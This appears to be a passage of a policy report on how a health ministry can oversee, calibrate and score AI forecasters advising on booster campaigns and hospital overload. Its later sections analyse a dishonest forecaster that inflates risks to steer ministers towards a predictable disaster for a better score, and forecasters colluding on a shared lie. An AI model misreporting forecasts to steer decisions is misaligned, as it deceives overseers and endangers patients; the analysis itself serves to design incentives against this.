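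However, officials who do everything themselves may get the numbers wrong. If officials in a workshop estimated the broad campaign's benefit at 12 points instead of 18, they would reject it because it costs 17, however much they had learned. The system's estimate is too rough to settle a decision this close, but the ministry would still do better to start from it, especially if the decision is one of many like it and nobody will need to improvise afterwards.

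An emergency plan is different because, if the hospitals start to overflow in January, officials will have only hours to act, probably in circumstances that no branch described exactly. Having worked through the plan beforehand may then help them more than a better estimate of how likely the emergency was.

For the booster decision, officials could spend an afternoon on the options and what they would do in each branch, while the system calculates the probabilities. They would then discuss any large gap between their own estimates and the system's. This keeps the parts of the exercise that depend on local knowledge and takes perhaps four hours per person, which would be hard to justify for a routine choice between two reminder letters.

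### Steering by choice, order and vividness

Leaving out a strong alternative can steer a decision even if every figure is right, and pruning bias makes the omission hard to notice. An AI system might learn to steer decisions if its developers reward it for forecasts that come true.

The order of figures can matter because people anchor on the first one they see. If the briefing opens with the targeted policy's 75% risk in a variant winter, the average of 40% may seem low, while opening with 10% would make it seem high. The system should open with the matched comparison, and it can alternate which policy comes first between briefings. If the department records the order, it can check after a few dozen decisions whether ministers tend to choose the policy they read about first.

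Adding vivid detail to a branch makes it easier to remember but less likely to happen. Suppose the system adds a nurses' strike to the variant branch, with ambulances queuing outside a named hospital. If the variant has a 30% chance and the strike has an independent 10% chance, the chance of both is 3%. An official who remembers the ambulances may plan as if that story were the forecast. Giving each branch the same length and the same kinds of detail reduces this risk. Dramatic stories are better kept for testing the emergency plan.

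The experiments on AI persuasion don't suggest that officials will do whatever a chatbot recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much to donate after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations did not differ. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the AI chat leaned towards what people already thought, yet it made their choices less polarised on average. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that language models are less persuasive when people think the models are politically biased.

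None of these experiments tested the effect of selecting which options to show. People can resist an argument when they recognise it as one, but they have nothing to argue with when an option is missing from the tree. The ministry should therefore worry more about who decides which options are included than about persuasive wording, and should show the list of rejected options to outside critics too.

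### Signs that staff are deferring

The easiest sign of deference to measure is how often staff change the system's output, but a team that never changes anything may have received only correct output. The department can tell the difference by planting errors in rehearsal briefings. For example, three teams could each review 40 briefings, ten of which contain a planted error.

| | Planted errors caught | Correct briefings wrongly changed | Share of all briefings changed |
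| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A | 2 of 10 | 1 of 30 | 8% |
| Team B | 9 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 68% |
| Team C | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 28% |

Team A is deferring to the system. Team B catches the most errors but distrusts the system so much that it spoils most of the good briefings. Team C is doing best, though the last column alone doesn't show this. Ten planted errors are only enough for a rough estimate, because a team that catches two of them could have a true detection rate from about 3% to 56%.

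Half of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing option or an unstated assumption about staffing, because a team trained to catch wrong numbers may still overlook what is missing. Most of the briefings should be correct, as in the radiologists' experiment, or staff will be more alert than they are at work. Planted errors should never go into a live briefing, because an uncaught one could reach a minister.

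If staff write down their own estimates before seeing the system's, the department can also measure how far they move toward it. An official who starts at 50%, sees a projection of 22% and ends at 29% has moved 21 of the 28 points, giving the system a weight of 75%. That would be reasonable if its errors are usually half the size of hers. A weight of 100% on every projection suggests too much deference, unless the record shows that her estimates add nothing. So does a weight that stays the same whether the system is projecting a familiar winter or the spread of a new kind of variant.

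Selective adherence needs a separate check. The department can sort projections by whether they support the policy ministers are known to favour, and compare how often staff query each kind. If staff query two of 20 favourable projections and 11 of 20 unfavourable ones, the overall rate of 13 in 40 would look healthy, but they are using the system to support a decision already made.

The department should take these measures from logs and drafts instead of asking staff whether they checked. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" seeing cues that had never been there. A short conversation can still be useful for testing whether an official understood a briefing. An official who has understood the booster briefing should be able to name, without looking at it, the assumption that would most easily reverse its recommendation.

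## Checking calibration when only one branch happens

In spring, officials will want to know whether the AI system's projections were accurate, but they will have an outcome for only one of the four branches. They can still learn something about the system, but only if somebody kept the right records in September.

### What to record when the briefing goes out

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is a good example of record-keeping. It published the final definition of every scenario before the modelling teams submitted their results. Each team then gave 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th, for every quantity it projected. If a briefing gives only "8,000 beds, range 6,000 to 11,000", the ministry can later check little more than whether the outcome fell inside that range. With 23 percentiles, it can check narrow ranges as well as wide ones and closely approximate the CRPS.

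| What the ministry records | What it needs the record for |
| --- | --- |
| The exact condition and outcome for every branch, with dates and thresholds | Deciding which branch happened |
| The 30% for the variant, the chance of overload in each branch, and 23 percentiles of peak demand | Scoring the projections |
| The projected 18-point difference and its range | Comparing it with later estimates of the campaign's effect |
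| Assumed inputs, such as 9,000 staffed beds and the share of invited adults who book | Telling a wrong assumption from a wrong model |
| The model version, the instructions, the data and the sources it found | Running the same system again |
| What ministers knew when they chose, and their reasons | Allowing for the fact that they chose |

The record should include the options that ministers rejected, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards. A department doesn't need to write its own software for this. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared infrastructure that modelling projects already use to process, evaluate and report projections.

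### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

The Hub ran 17 rounds from December 2020 to April 2023 (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2024, *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*). The main check on the accuracy of its projections, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023), covers the 14 rounds the Hub had released publicly by November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, usually under four scenarios.

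A projection can miss because the world departed from the scenario, or because the model would have been wrong even if the scenario had come true. Howerton and colleagues separated these two errors in four steps:

1. They checked whether reality fell between the low and high values that the scenarios assumed, for example for vaccine uptake. They had enough data to check 19 of the 28 pairs of values, and 14 of those pairs contained the real value (for at least half of the weeks, where the scenario gave weekly figures).
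2. They dropped every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated passed 50% prevalence nationally. This removed 79 of the 400 projected weeks.
3. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if the data couldn't separate them. The Johns Hopkins University dataset they used for cases and deaths ended in March 2023, so they had 292 weeks to score, 173 of them with two scenarios. These "plausible scenario-weeks" made up 31% of the total.
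4. They scored the projections for those weeks by interval coverage and by the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS.

Unanticipated variants disrupted seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16). The teams also took about five weeks to turn finished scenarios into published projections, which used up part of the time before the next variant. A ministry that issues a briefing in September could therefore find by February that none of its branches matches what is happening that winter.

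In the plausible scenario-weeks, the 95% ranges from the Hub's ensemble, which combines all the teams' models, contained 79% of the case counts and 80% of the hospital admission counts. For the median single model, the figures were 40% and 42%. Outcomes fell outside the ensemble's ranges about four times as often as they should have, and outside a typical single model's ranges about 12 times as often. Howerton and colleagues nevertheless describe the ensemble's coverage as near the target. A ministry with only one model should assume that its ranges are much too narrow until it has evidence that they aren't.

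The separation also shows whether the scenarios or the models need fixing. In December 2021, Omicron overtook scenarios that had not included it, which revealed nothing about the quality of the models. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios had bracketed how easily the Delta variant spread, but the projections missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues attribute this to several things the models got wrong, including how quickly vaccine protection faded and how people behaved after a quiet early summer. Better scenarios would have helped with Omicron but not with most of the Delta error.

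Coverage alone doesn't show whether a projection was useful, since a range from zero to infinity would cover every outcome. The ensemble's scores for hospital admissions were 39% better than those of a naive model that assumed admissions would stay level, but 41% worse than those of forecasts made four weeks ahead, which had more recent data for most of the period. The ensemble was weakest at predicting increases. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, its central estimate showed a rise only 24% of the time.

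### Running the projection again with the real inputs

Even the closest scenario differs somewhat from what happened. If the models were well calibrated and the evaluators had chosen the right scenarios, the plausible scenario-weeks should have scored better than the rest. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues conclude that in the other 18, the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

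They suggest running the models again with the assumptions corrected, which is a more exact check. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* makes the same case about SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisers during the pandemic. Before England lifted most of its restrictions in July 2021, SAGE could have fed real changes in people's movements into its earlier models to see whether they then predicted the disease correctly, but it never did.

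Suppose the ministry's system assumed that 60% of invited adults would take the booster, but only 45% did.

| | Peak demand (beds) |
| --- | --- |
| Original projection, with 60% uptake | 8,000 |
| Same system, with the real 45% uptake | 8,900 |
| What happened | 9,400 |

The original projection was 1,400 beds too low. The wrong assumption about uptake accounts for 900 of these and the model for the other 500. If the peak had been exactly 8,000, the projection would have looked perfect, but only because the two errors cancelled out. The second run would have shown that the model was 900 beds too high, and the ministry couldn't count on the errors cancelling out again.

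A version of the language model released in spring may have been trained on text about the winter it is supposed to project. The ministry therefore has to keep the September version available and block every source published after the original date.

### Branches far from what happened

Neither method can test a branch that didn't happen. Suppose two systems both put the risk under the broad policy at 22%, but one puts the risk under the targeted policy at 40% and the other at 25%. The first system's forecasts imply that choosing the broad policy over the targeted one cuts the risk by 18 points, while the second's imply a cut of 3. If the ministry always chooses the broad policy, both systems will build up the same record.

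The Hub's evaluation has this gap where the projections mattered most. Two of the Hub's rounds directly informed the September 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. That decision depended on the contrast between scenarios with different booster campaigns, and Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to assess how accurate such contrasts were.

A good record on branches close to what happened is also weak evidence about distant ones, because the further a branch is from history, the more its result depends on assumptions nobody can check. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* simulated 2021 without people's voluntary caution and got huge waves of infection. The simulation kept the government's restrictions at their real strength and dates, but the government had imposed them in response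 to the epidemic, so it would presumably have acted differently in a much worse one. The paper advises readers to interpret the exact numbers very cautiously.

### Combining models without losing the spread

Part of the ensemble's advantage over single models came from the way the Hub combined them. Suppose one model projects a peak of 10,000 new cases a week and another projects 30,000. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1,000. There are two common ways to combine them:

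- **Average the probabilities.** For each number of cases x, take the average of the two models' chances that the peak will be x or lower: F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x). Statisticians call this the linear opinion pool.
- **Average the quantiles.** For each percentile θ, take the average of the two models' values: F⁻¹(θ) = ½F₁⁻¹(θ) + ½F₂⁻¹(θ). This is the Vincent average.

Both combinations have a mean of 20,000, but the 95% range is about 8,400 to 31,600 when we average probabilities and 18,000 to 22,000 when we average quantiles. (The lower model supplies half of the averaged probability, so the average's 2.5% point is that model's 5% point, 1.645 standard deviations below 10,000.) The quantile average puts nearly all its probability on a peak around 20,000, which has practically no chance under either model.

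The formula for the pool's variance shows where the extra width comes from:

Variance of the pool = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

The pool's variance here is 1,000² + 10,000², so its standard deviation is about 10,050. The second term comes from the disagreement between the models, and averaging quantiles removes it. If hospitals can manage 25,000 new cases a week, the chance of exceeding that is 50% under the pool and almost zero under the quantile average.

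The right method for combining the models depends on why they disagree, as Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. If each model represents a different possible truth, such as immunity that fades or immunity that lasts, the disagreement is real uncertainty and the combination should keep it. If the models are noisy estimates of the same thing, the disagreement is mostly noise that averaging should remove.

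Their simulated epidemics support this. When the models disagreed about whether immunity faded, averaging probabilities gave a better CRPS for total cases in 84% of simulated outcomes. For the size of the peak, which fading immunity hardly affected, averaging quantiles did better in 71% of outcomes when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

The Hub came to treat its models as different hypotheses and averaged their probabilities. From the fourth round, it also left out the highest and lowest probability at each value, so that one outlying model couldn't stretch the range. In theory, averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated models produces ranges that are too wide unless the models are identical. The individual models' ranges were much too narrow, so the extra width helped.

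Other pandemic projects found something similar. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* found that single models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that combined projections fitted the data more closely than individual models did during the Omicron waves in England.

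The ministry may need both averaging methods. If it runs the same language model ten times with the same instructions, the answers differ mostly by chance, so it makes sense to average the quantiles. If it has three epidemiological models with different assumptions about immunity, it should average their probabilities. It can't test its choice of method on branches that never happen, so it should also check whether the other method would change the decision.

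### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors can be detected as soon as the system writes the branches. For example, the ministry's branches imply a 22% risk of overload under the broad policy. If the system answers "30%" when asked for that overall risk in a separate session, the two estimates are inconsistent. The same check works for the targeted policy, even if ministers never adopt it.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automatic test. Two of them apply directly to branches:

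- **The conditional rule:** P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B). A 30% chance of a variant and a 50% risk of overload if it comes imply a 15% chance of both.
- **The weighted-average rule:** P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A). This is the sum that gives 22%, with 15% from winters with the variant and 7% from winters without it.

They measured the size of a contradiction by how much a gambler could be certain of winning from it. At the system's own odds, £15 buys a bet that pays £100 if the variant comes and the hospitals overflow, and £7 buys one that pays £100 if they overflow without the variant. The gambler can spend that £22 and sell the system a £100 bet on overload for £30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the gambler keeps £8. (The paper's actual measure uses a logarithmic version of this, which penalises contradictions more when probabilities are close to 0 or 100%.)

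The test covered forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. Paleka and colleagues counted only contradictions at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, broke the conditional rule in 41% of cases on questions from forecasting sites and 66% on those from news articles.

Forecasters that broke the conditional rule more tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. Violations of the weighted-average rule were much less closely related to Brier scores, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. Part of the link for the conditional rule probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Still, the link suggests that the ministry should ask for the chance of "a variant and overload" as well as the overall risk.

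Some current models do better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the weighted-average rule. Each model read a short set of records and judged something they didn't state directly, such as whether a news source was careful. The overall answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the weighted averages implied by their other answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, so a gap of 8 points from either would be unusual. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

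Potash knew the correct answers and found that larger contradictions went with larger errors in every model. A contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. The system worked out the 22% in parts, but that doesn't make it more reliable than the 30%. Across all the questions, the figure implied by the parts was closer to the truth only 39–49% of the time, depending on the model.

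Two models in the test also confused the observational and interventional conditionals. One question gave counts of batteries that technicians had charged slowly or quickly. The technicians had chosen the method partly by production line, which also affected how long the batteries lasted. Asked what would happen if someone charged a battery slowly regardless of its line, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the raw rate of 67%, although its own answers for each line implied the correct figure of 60.5%. The ministry can run the same check by asking a model for the effect of imposing the broad campaign, asking separately for the figures needed to calculate it, and comparing the results.

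Officials who find a contradiction shouldn't just adjust the numbers to make them consistent. Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of adjustment and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches.

| Remedy | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Contradictions removed |
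| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | All |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | About half |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | 82–90% |

The trained model's improvement fell to 2.7% when it couldn't see the reasoning, so officials should ask why the two figures differ. The 30% might include a nurses' strike that the branches left out, in which case the ministry needs to change them.

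Passing every consistency check is little evidence that a system's probabilities are accurate. A system that gave a 90% risk of overload with the variant, 60% without it and 69% overall would be consistent but badly wrong on the ministry's figures. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) makes the general point that showing probabilities are coherent does not test them against what happens. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question would pass several of their checks.

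### Comparing projections with estimated counterfactuals

Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened under the other policy with a quasi-experiment, which uses a rule or an accident of timing that divides people almost at random. Under the targeted policy, for example, people aged 64 and 66 are similar, but only the 66-year-olds get the offer. Comparing their admissions gives an estimate of the offer's effect around that age, but not for 30-year-olds.

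Staggered campaigns give another estimate. Suppose some regions offer boosters to all adults a year before the rest. Peak weekly admissions fall from 50 to 40 per 100,000 people in the early regions, and from 50 to 46 in the others. The extra drop of 6 per 100,000 in the early regions is the estimated effect of the campaign, if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The ministry can compare this estimate with the system's projection.

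Both figures have errors, so a gap between them doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong. If the system projected a reduction of 9 with a standard error of 1.5, and the estimate of 6 has a standard error of 2, the gap of 3 has a standard error of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so chance could easily produce it. One comparison is weak evidence, but 50 would show whether the system usually overstates the effects of policies.

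Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *No Note Is an Island*. They used five changes that the Chinese social network Weibo made to its fact-checking feature between 2023 and 2025, such as paying users for approved corrections. For each one, they fitted a statistical model to data from before the change and projected what would have happened without it. They asked AI systems whether each of four measures of activity had risen, fallen or stayed within 20% of that projection, over the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90, which made 40 questions. The systems saw the text of the new policy and up to 90 days of earlier data.

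| Forecaster | Correct overall | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 people who knew the feature (average) | 50.0% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% | 53.3% | 25.0% |

Answering "increase" every time would have scored 40%. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the people is about seven questions, and the 40 questions come from only five policy changes, so the lead could be partly luck. The changes also happened before these models came out, so their training data may include the results. When Fan and colleagues used the models to guide simulations of daily activity, the simulated results barely correlated with what happened.

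The answer key is uncertain too. Weibo widened access to the feature on 7 November 2023 and increased the exposure of corrections on 20 December. Most of days 29 to 90 after the first change came after the second, so the data can't separate the two changes' effects. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their records can't establish what the policies caused.

Any estimate that extends an earlier trend has a similar weakness. *Divergent Organism-Specific Trajectories of Multidrug Resistance Across the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of a Mexican hospital, warns that nobody can test whether the old trend would have continued. For one kind of resistant bacteria, extending the straight line from before the pandemic eventually gave an impossible rate of −5%. The ministry should give estimates based on a single trend much less weight than those based on a lottery, an age limit or a staggered start.

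### How many winters it takes

Even without any of these problems, one outcome a year is very little data. If the true chance of overload is p and the ministry observes n winters, the 95% margin of error on the observed rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). Suppose the system's figures are exactly right, and the ministry has run 30 broad winters and 10 targeted ones:

- Broad: 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 30) = 15 points either way
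- Targeted: 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 10) = 30 points either way

After 40 years, the ministry could only narrow the risk under the broad policy to between about 7% and 37%. The margin of error on the difference between the policies would be 34 points, too wide to confirm that the 18-point benefit was real. Checking the 22% estimate to within 5 points would take about 264 winters under the broad policy.

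The obvious solution is to pool projections on different subjects. If departments across the government collected 200 projections of about 30% whose conditions came true, they could estimate the true frequency of the projected outcomes to within about 6 points. That would be a useful test of whether outcomes the system puts at 30% generally happen about 30% of the time, but it wouldn't show whether the system's projections about boosters are any good.

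Pooling regions or weeks helps much less than it seems to, because the same virus hits them all. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of r, the outcomes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two. The Hub produced nearly 1.8 million projections, but most concerned the same few waves in neighbouring states and successive weeks. Its coverage figure of 79% is therefore much less certain than the number of projections suggests.

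### When ministers choose the branch

More winters won't help if ministers choose policies for reasons related to the outcome. In the earlier record of 1,000 winters, ministries usually ran broad campaigns when they saw a variant coming. Suppose an AI system had given the correct 22% and 40% before each of those winters, when nobody yet knew about the variant.

| Policy | Projected risk | Overloads in winters that ran it |
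| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 22% | 134 of 380 (35%) |
| Targeted | 40% | 185 of 620 (30%) |

Although the system was right, an auditor would conclude that it was badly wrong about both policies and had ranked them in the wrong order. With 380 broad winters, the margin of error is only about 5 points, so the auditor would be confident in that conclusion.

As before, splitting the winters by whether the variant came solves the problem, because the rates then match the projections for all four branches. So the ministry has to record what ministers knew when they chose. If they also acted on a confidential staffing report that nobody filed, splitting by variant won't be enough.

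Choosing policies on the basis of the projections creates another bias. Suppose policies A and B both carry a true risk of 30%, and the system's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 points too low or 10 points too high. The estimates are right on average, but if ministers pick the policy with the lower estimate, the estimate for that policy will tend to be too low.

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for the policy chosen | Estimate for the policy rejected |
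| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 25% | 35% |

Hospitals will overflow in 30% of winters under the chosen policies, compared with the system's average estimate of 25%, so the system will look too optimistic. Its estimates for the rejected policies are too pessimistic by the same amount, but the ministry can't observe this because those policies are never carried out. Adding 5 points to every estimate would correct the average for the chosen policies and make the estimates for the rejected ones worse.

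Lotteries remove both biases. When ministers have no strong preference, or when only some regions can start early, the ministry can draw lots and record the odds. If every option had a known chance of selection, a scoring method can also correct for how the option was chosen. But no correction can supply outcomes for an option that nobody picks. If ministries always choose the broad option once a variant appears, the 75% estimate for a targeted winter with a variant will never be tested, and the only evidence about it will come from simulated winters and trials.

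## Scoring and training a forecaster whose advice changes the decision

Developers train AI forecasters by rewarding accurate forecasts, and a ministry might likewise pay a supplier for accuracy. Rewarding accuracy works for elections and share prices, which the forecast hardly affects. It can fail badly when the forecast influences which policy the government chooses, because some policies have more predictable results than others.

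Suppose the ministry considers a third option, running no campaign, which carries a 95% risk of overload this year instead of the 55% in the earlier example. For simplicity, ministers ignore costs and choose the option with the lowest stated risk. In spring, the ministry gives the forecast for the chosen option a Brier score, where lower is better.

| | Broad | Targeted | No campaign | Ministry chooses | Expected Brier score |
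| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest report | 22% | 40% | 95% | Broad | 0.17 |
| Dishonest report | 99% | 99% | 95% | No campaign | 0.05 |

The dishonest forecaster gets a much better score by steering the ministry into a predictable disaster. Its record also looks excellent, because hospitals overflow in 19 out of 20 such winters, matching its 95% forecast. Nobody can show that the two 99% figures were false, since the ministry never runs either campaign.

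If the true risk is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

An honest forecast reduces the first part to zero. The second part comes from chance, and is 0.17 for the broad policy, 0.24 for the targeted one and 0.05 for no campaign. A weather forecaster can't change the second part, but a forecaster that influences the choice of policy can. Other standard scores have the same flaw, because the expected score always improves as the outcome gets closer to certain.

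### Why no standard score works

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes the best-known negative result, which Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010. When a single forecaster advises a decision-maker who always picks the option that looks best, a symmetric score, which ignores the outcomes the decision-maker prefers, can't guarantee both that the forecast for the best option is honest and that the decision-maker chooses that option.

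In the ministry's example, the forecast for the chosen option was true. Boeken and colleagues prove that a standard score can reward a false forecast for the chosen policy, unless something more is known about how the decision-maker responds to forecasts. Their theorem assumes that each branch has a correct forecast, which the forecaster can't change by publishing it. Suppose the true risk without a campaign is 95%, and ministers skip the campaign if the stated risk is 90% or less and otherwise choose the broad policy. Reporting 95% leads to the broad policy and an expected score of 0.17. Reporting 90% leads to no campaign and a better (lower) expected score of 0.05.

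Decision markets have a similar problem. A decision market runs a conditional prediction market for each option and picks an option based on the prices. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is likelier to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can profit only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. So the trader pushes B's price below 70%, and the manager hires the worse developer. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that the trader loses no money on this manipulation, because bets on B are then void.

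### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. This is inverse-probability scoring. Suppose the ministry gives the option with the lowest stated risk a 98% chance and the other two 1% each, then draws lots. An honest forecaster faces these scores:

| What happens | Chance | Brier score | Score after dividing |
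| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad, hospitals cope | 76% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Broad, hospitals overflow | 22% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Targeted, hospitals cope | 0.6% | 0.16 | 16 |
| Targeted, hospitals overflow | 0.4% | 0.36 | 36 |
| No campaign, hospitals cope | 0.05% | 0.90 | 90 |
| No campaign, hospitals overflow | 0.95% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

When an option with a 1% chance is chosen, its score is multiplied by 100, so each option counts equally on average. The honest forecaster's expected score is 0.17 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.46, whichever option has the 98% chance. The forecaster that reports 99% for both campaigns has an expected score of 1.40, so lying now worsens its score.

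That argument holds only if the forecaster optimizes nothing but its average score. The lie hurts the forecaster's score only if the ministry draws one of the two campaigns, which has a 2% chance each year. A liar therefore has an 82% chance of avoiding that for ten winters, with an average score of about 0.05 against the honest forecaster's 0.17. A supplier on a ten-year contract might take that risk. Shrinking the lottery makes this worse. At a chance of 0.1% the multiplier is a thousand, and Chen and colleagues prove that the most the decision-maker could have to pay has no upper limit as the chance approaches zero.

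They also prove that the lottery is unavoidable, because a score can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of selection. No health minister could defend a lottery that might cancel a vaccination campaign and leave a 95% risk of overload. The method is much more practical when ministers would accept any of the options in the lottery. If each region has an even chance of a broad or a targeted campaign, the scores only double. The ministry then gets honest forecasts for both campaigns, but it still can't reward honesty about what would happen without a campaign.

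### Paying for good results

The ministry could instead give the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that scores which reward honest recommendations amount to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision-maker's success. Suppose the ministry offers 100 shares, each paying £1 if the hospitals cope, at prices that rise from 1p for the first to £1 for the last.

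| Policy | Chance that hospitals cope | Shares bought | Cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 78% | 78 | £30.81 | £60.84 | £30.03 |
| Targeted | 60% | 60 | £18.30 | £36.00 | £17.70 |
| No campaign | 5% | 5 | £0.15 | £0.25 | £0.10 |

The forecaster buys until the price reaches its own estimate, so the number of shares it buys reveals that estimate. It also earns most when the ministry chooses the best policy. Persuading ministers not to run a campaign would cut its expected profit from £30 to 10p.

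This approach assumes that the ministry can put a value on every result before it decides. Ministers would have to state how much campaign spending it is worth to avoid an overload, and an opponent would soon quote the figure. The forecaster also gains from anything that makes the hospitals appear to cope, so it shouldn't help compile the bed statistics.

Shares also can't reward accuracy about everything the ministry wants to know. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a score that doesn't distort the recommendation can strictly reward honesty about the recommended option's expected value, but not about other features of the forecast. For example, if the ministry also paid for an accurate 90th percentile of bed demand, the forecaster would have a reason to recommend policies that make demand easy to predict. The forecaster also has no reason to be accurate about rejected policies, since it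 would earn the same £30 if it put the targeted policy's risk at 90% instead of 40%.

Boeken and colleagues' first solution adds a small accuracy reward to a payment based on results. The accuracy reward has to be smaller than the gap in value between any two policies, so that it can't change which one the forecaster prefers. With a campaign cost of 17 points, the broad policy is worth 78 − 17 = 61 points and the targeted policy 60, so the accuracy reward would have to be less than one point, which is 1% of the value of avoiding an overload. The ministry would also need to know the gap in advance, which is much of what it is asking the forecaster to find out.

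### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two forecasters, each gets the other's Brier score minus its own. If both are honest, both get zero under every policy, so neither gains by steering the ministry towards a predictable policy.

Suppose both forecasters report 99% for the two campaigns and 95% for no campaign. Each scores zero. If one reports the truth instead, the average forecast for the broad policy falls to 60.5%, the lowest of the three, and the ministry chooses it. The honest forecaster then beats its rival by (0.99 − 0.22)² = 0.59. The shared lie is unstable because either forecaster can raise its score by telling the truth. Hudson proves that among symmetric scores, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives the right incentives when the decision-maker wants the best option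 every time.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose both know the broad policy's risk is 22%, but only one knows that the targeted policy's is 40%, while the other thinks it is 60%. If the ministry chooses the broad policy, their scores tie. But the better-informed forecaster can report 99% for the broad policy, raising its average forecast to 60.5%. The ministry then chooses the targeted policy, whose average is 50%, and the better-informed forecaster expects to win by (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.04. The ministry could block this lie by using the more favourable forecast for each policy instead of the average, but then it would often act on whichever forecast was too optimistic.

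A government could try this scheme more easily than the others, because it needs no price on an overload and no lottery. It would need forecasters that have similar information and don't collude, and two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. The scheme also gives forecasters only weak reasons to be honest about rejected policies. Hudson shows that adding a lottery helps with this problem, and that the lottery can be limited to options the decision-maker is willing to risk.

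### Taking luck out of the score

Boeken and colleagues' second solution goes back to the two parts of the Brier score and subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance. If n cases follow the same policy and the observed rate of overload is r, the score is:

(r − f)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

Suppose 20 regions run a broad campaign, each with an independent 22% risk, and five of them overflow. The observed rate is 25%, so an honest forecast of 22% scores 0.0009 − 0.0099 = −0.009. Scores can be negative, but an honest forecaster averages zero under every policy, so it no longer scores better on average when policymakers choose a predictable disaster over a good policy with uncertain results.

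Under this method, a misleading forecast no longer has a lower expected score than an honest one, either. A forecaster that reports 99% for both campaigns and 95% for no campaign still leads the ministry to choose no campaign, and its expected score is still zero. The method removes the incentive to mislead the ministry but doesn't reward good advice. It also needs at least two independent outcomes for each policy it scores. A national booster decision provides only one a year, and regions sharing an epidemic aren't independent, but a department that sends reminder letters to thousands of people could already use the method.

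Each of these schemes needs something the ministry probably can't provide for the national decision. It is safer to train the forecaster on something else and not tie its reward to that decision.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers train most AI forecasters with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks are usually prediction-market questions that have already closed, and the model is given only sources that were available before the question closed.

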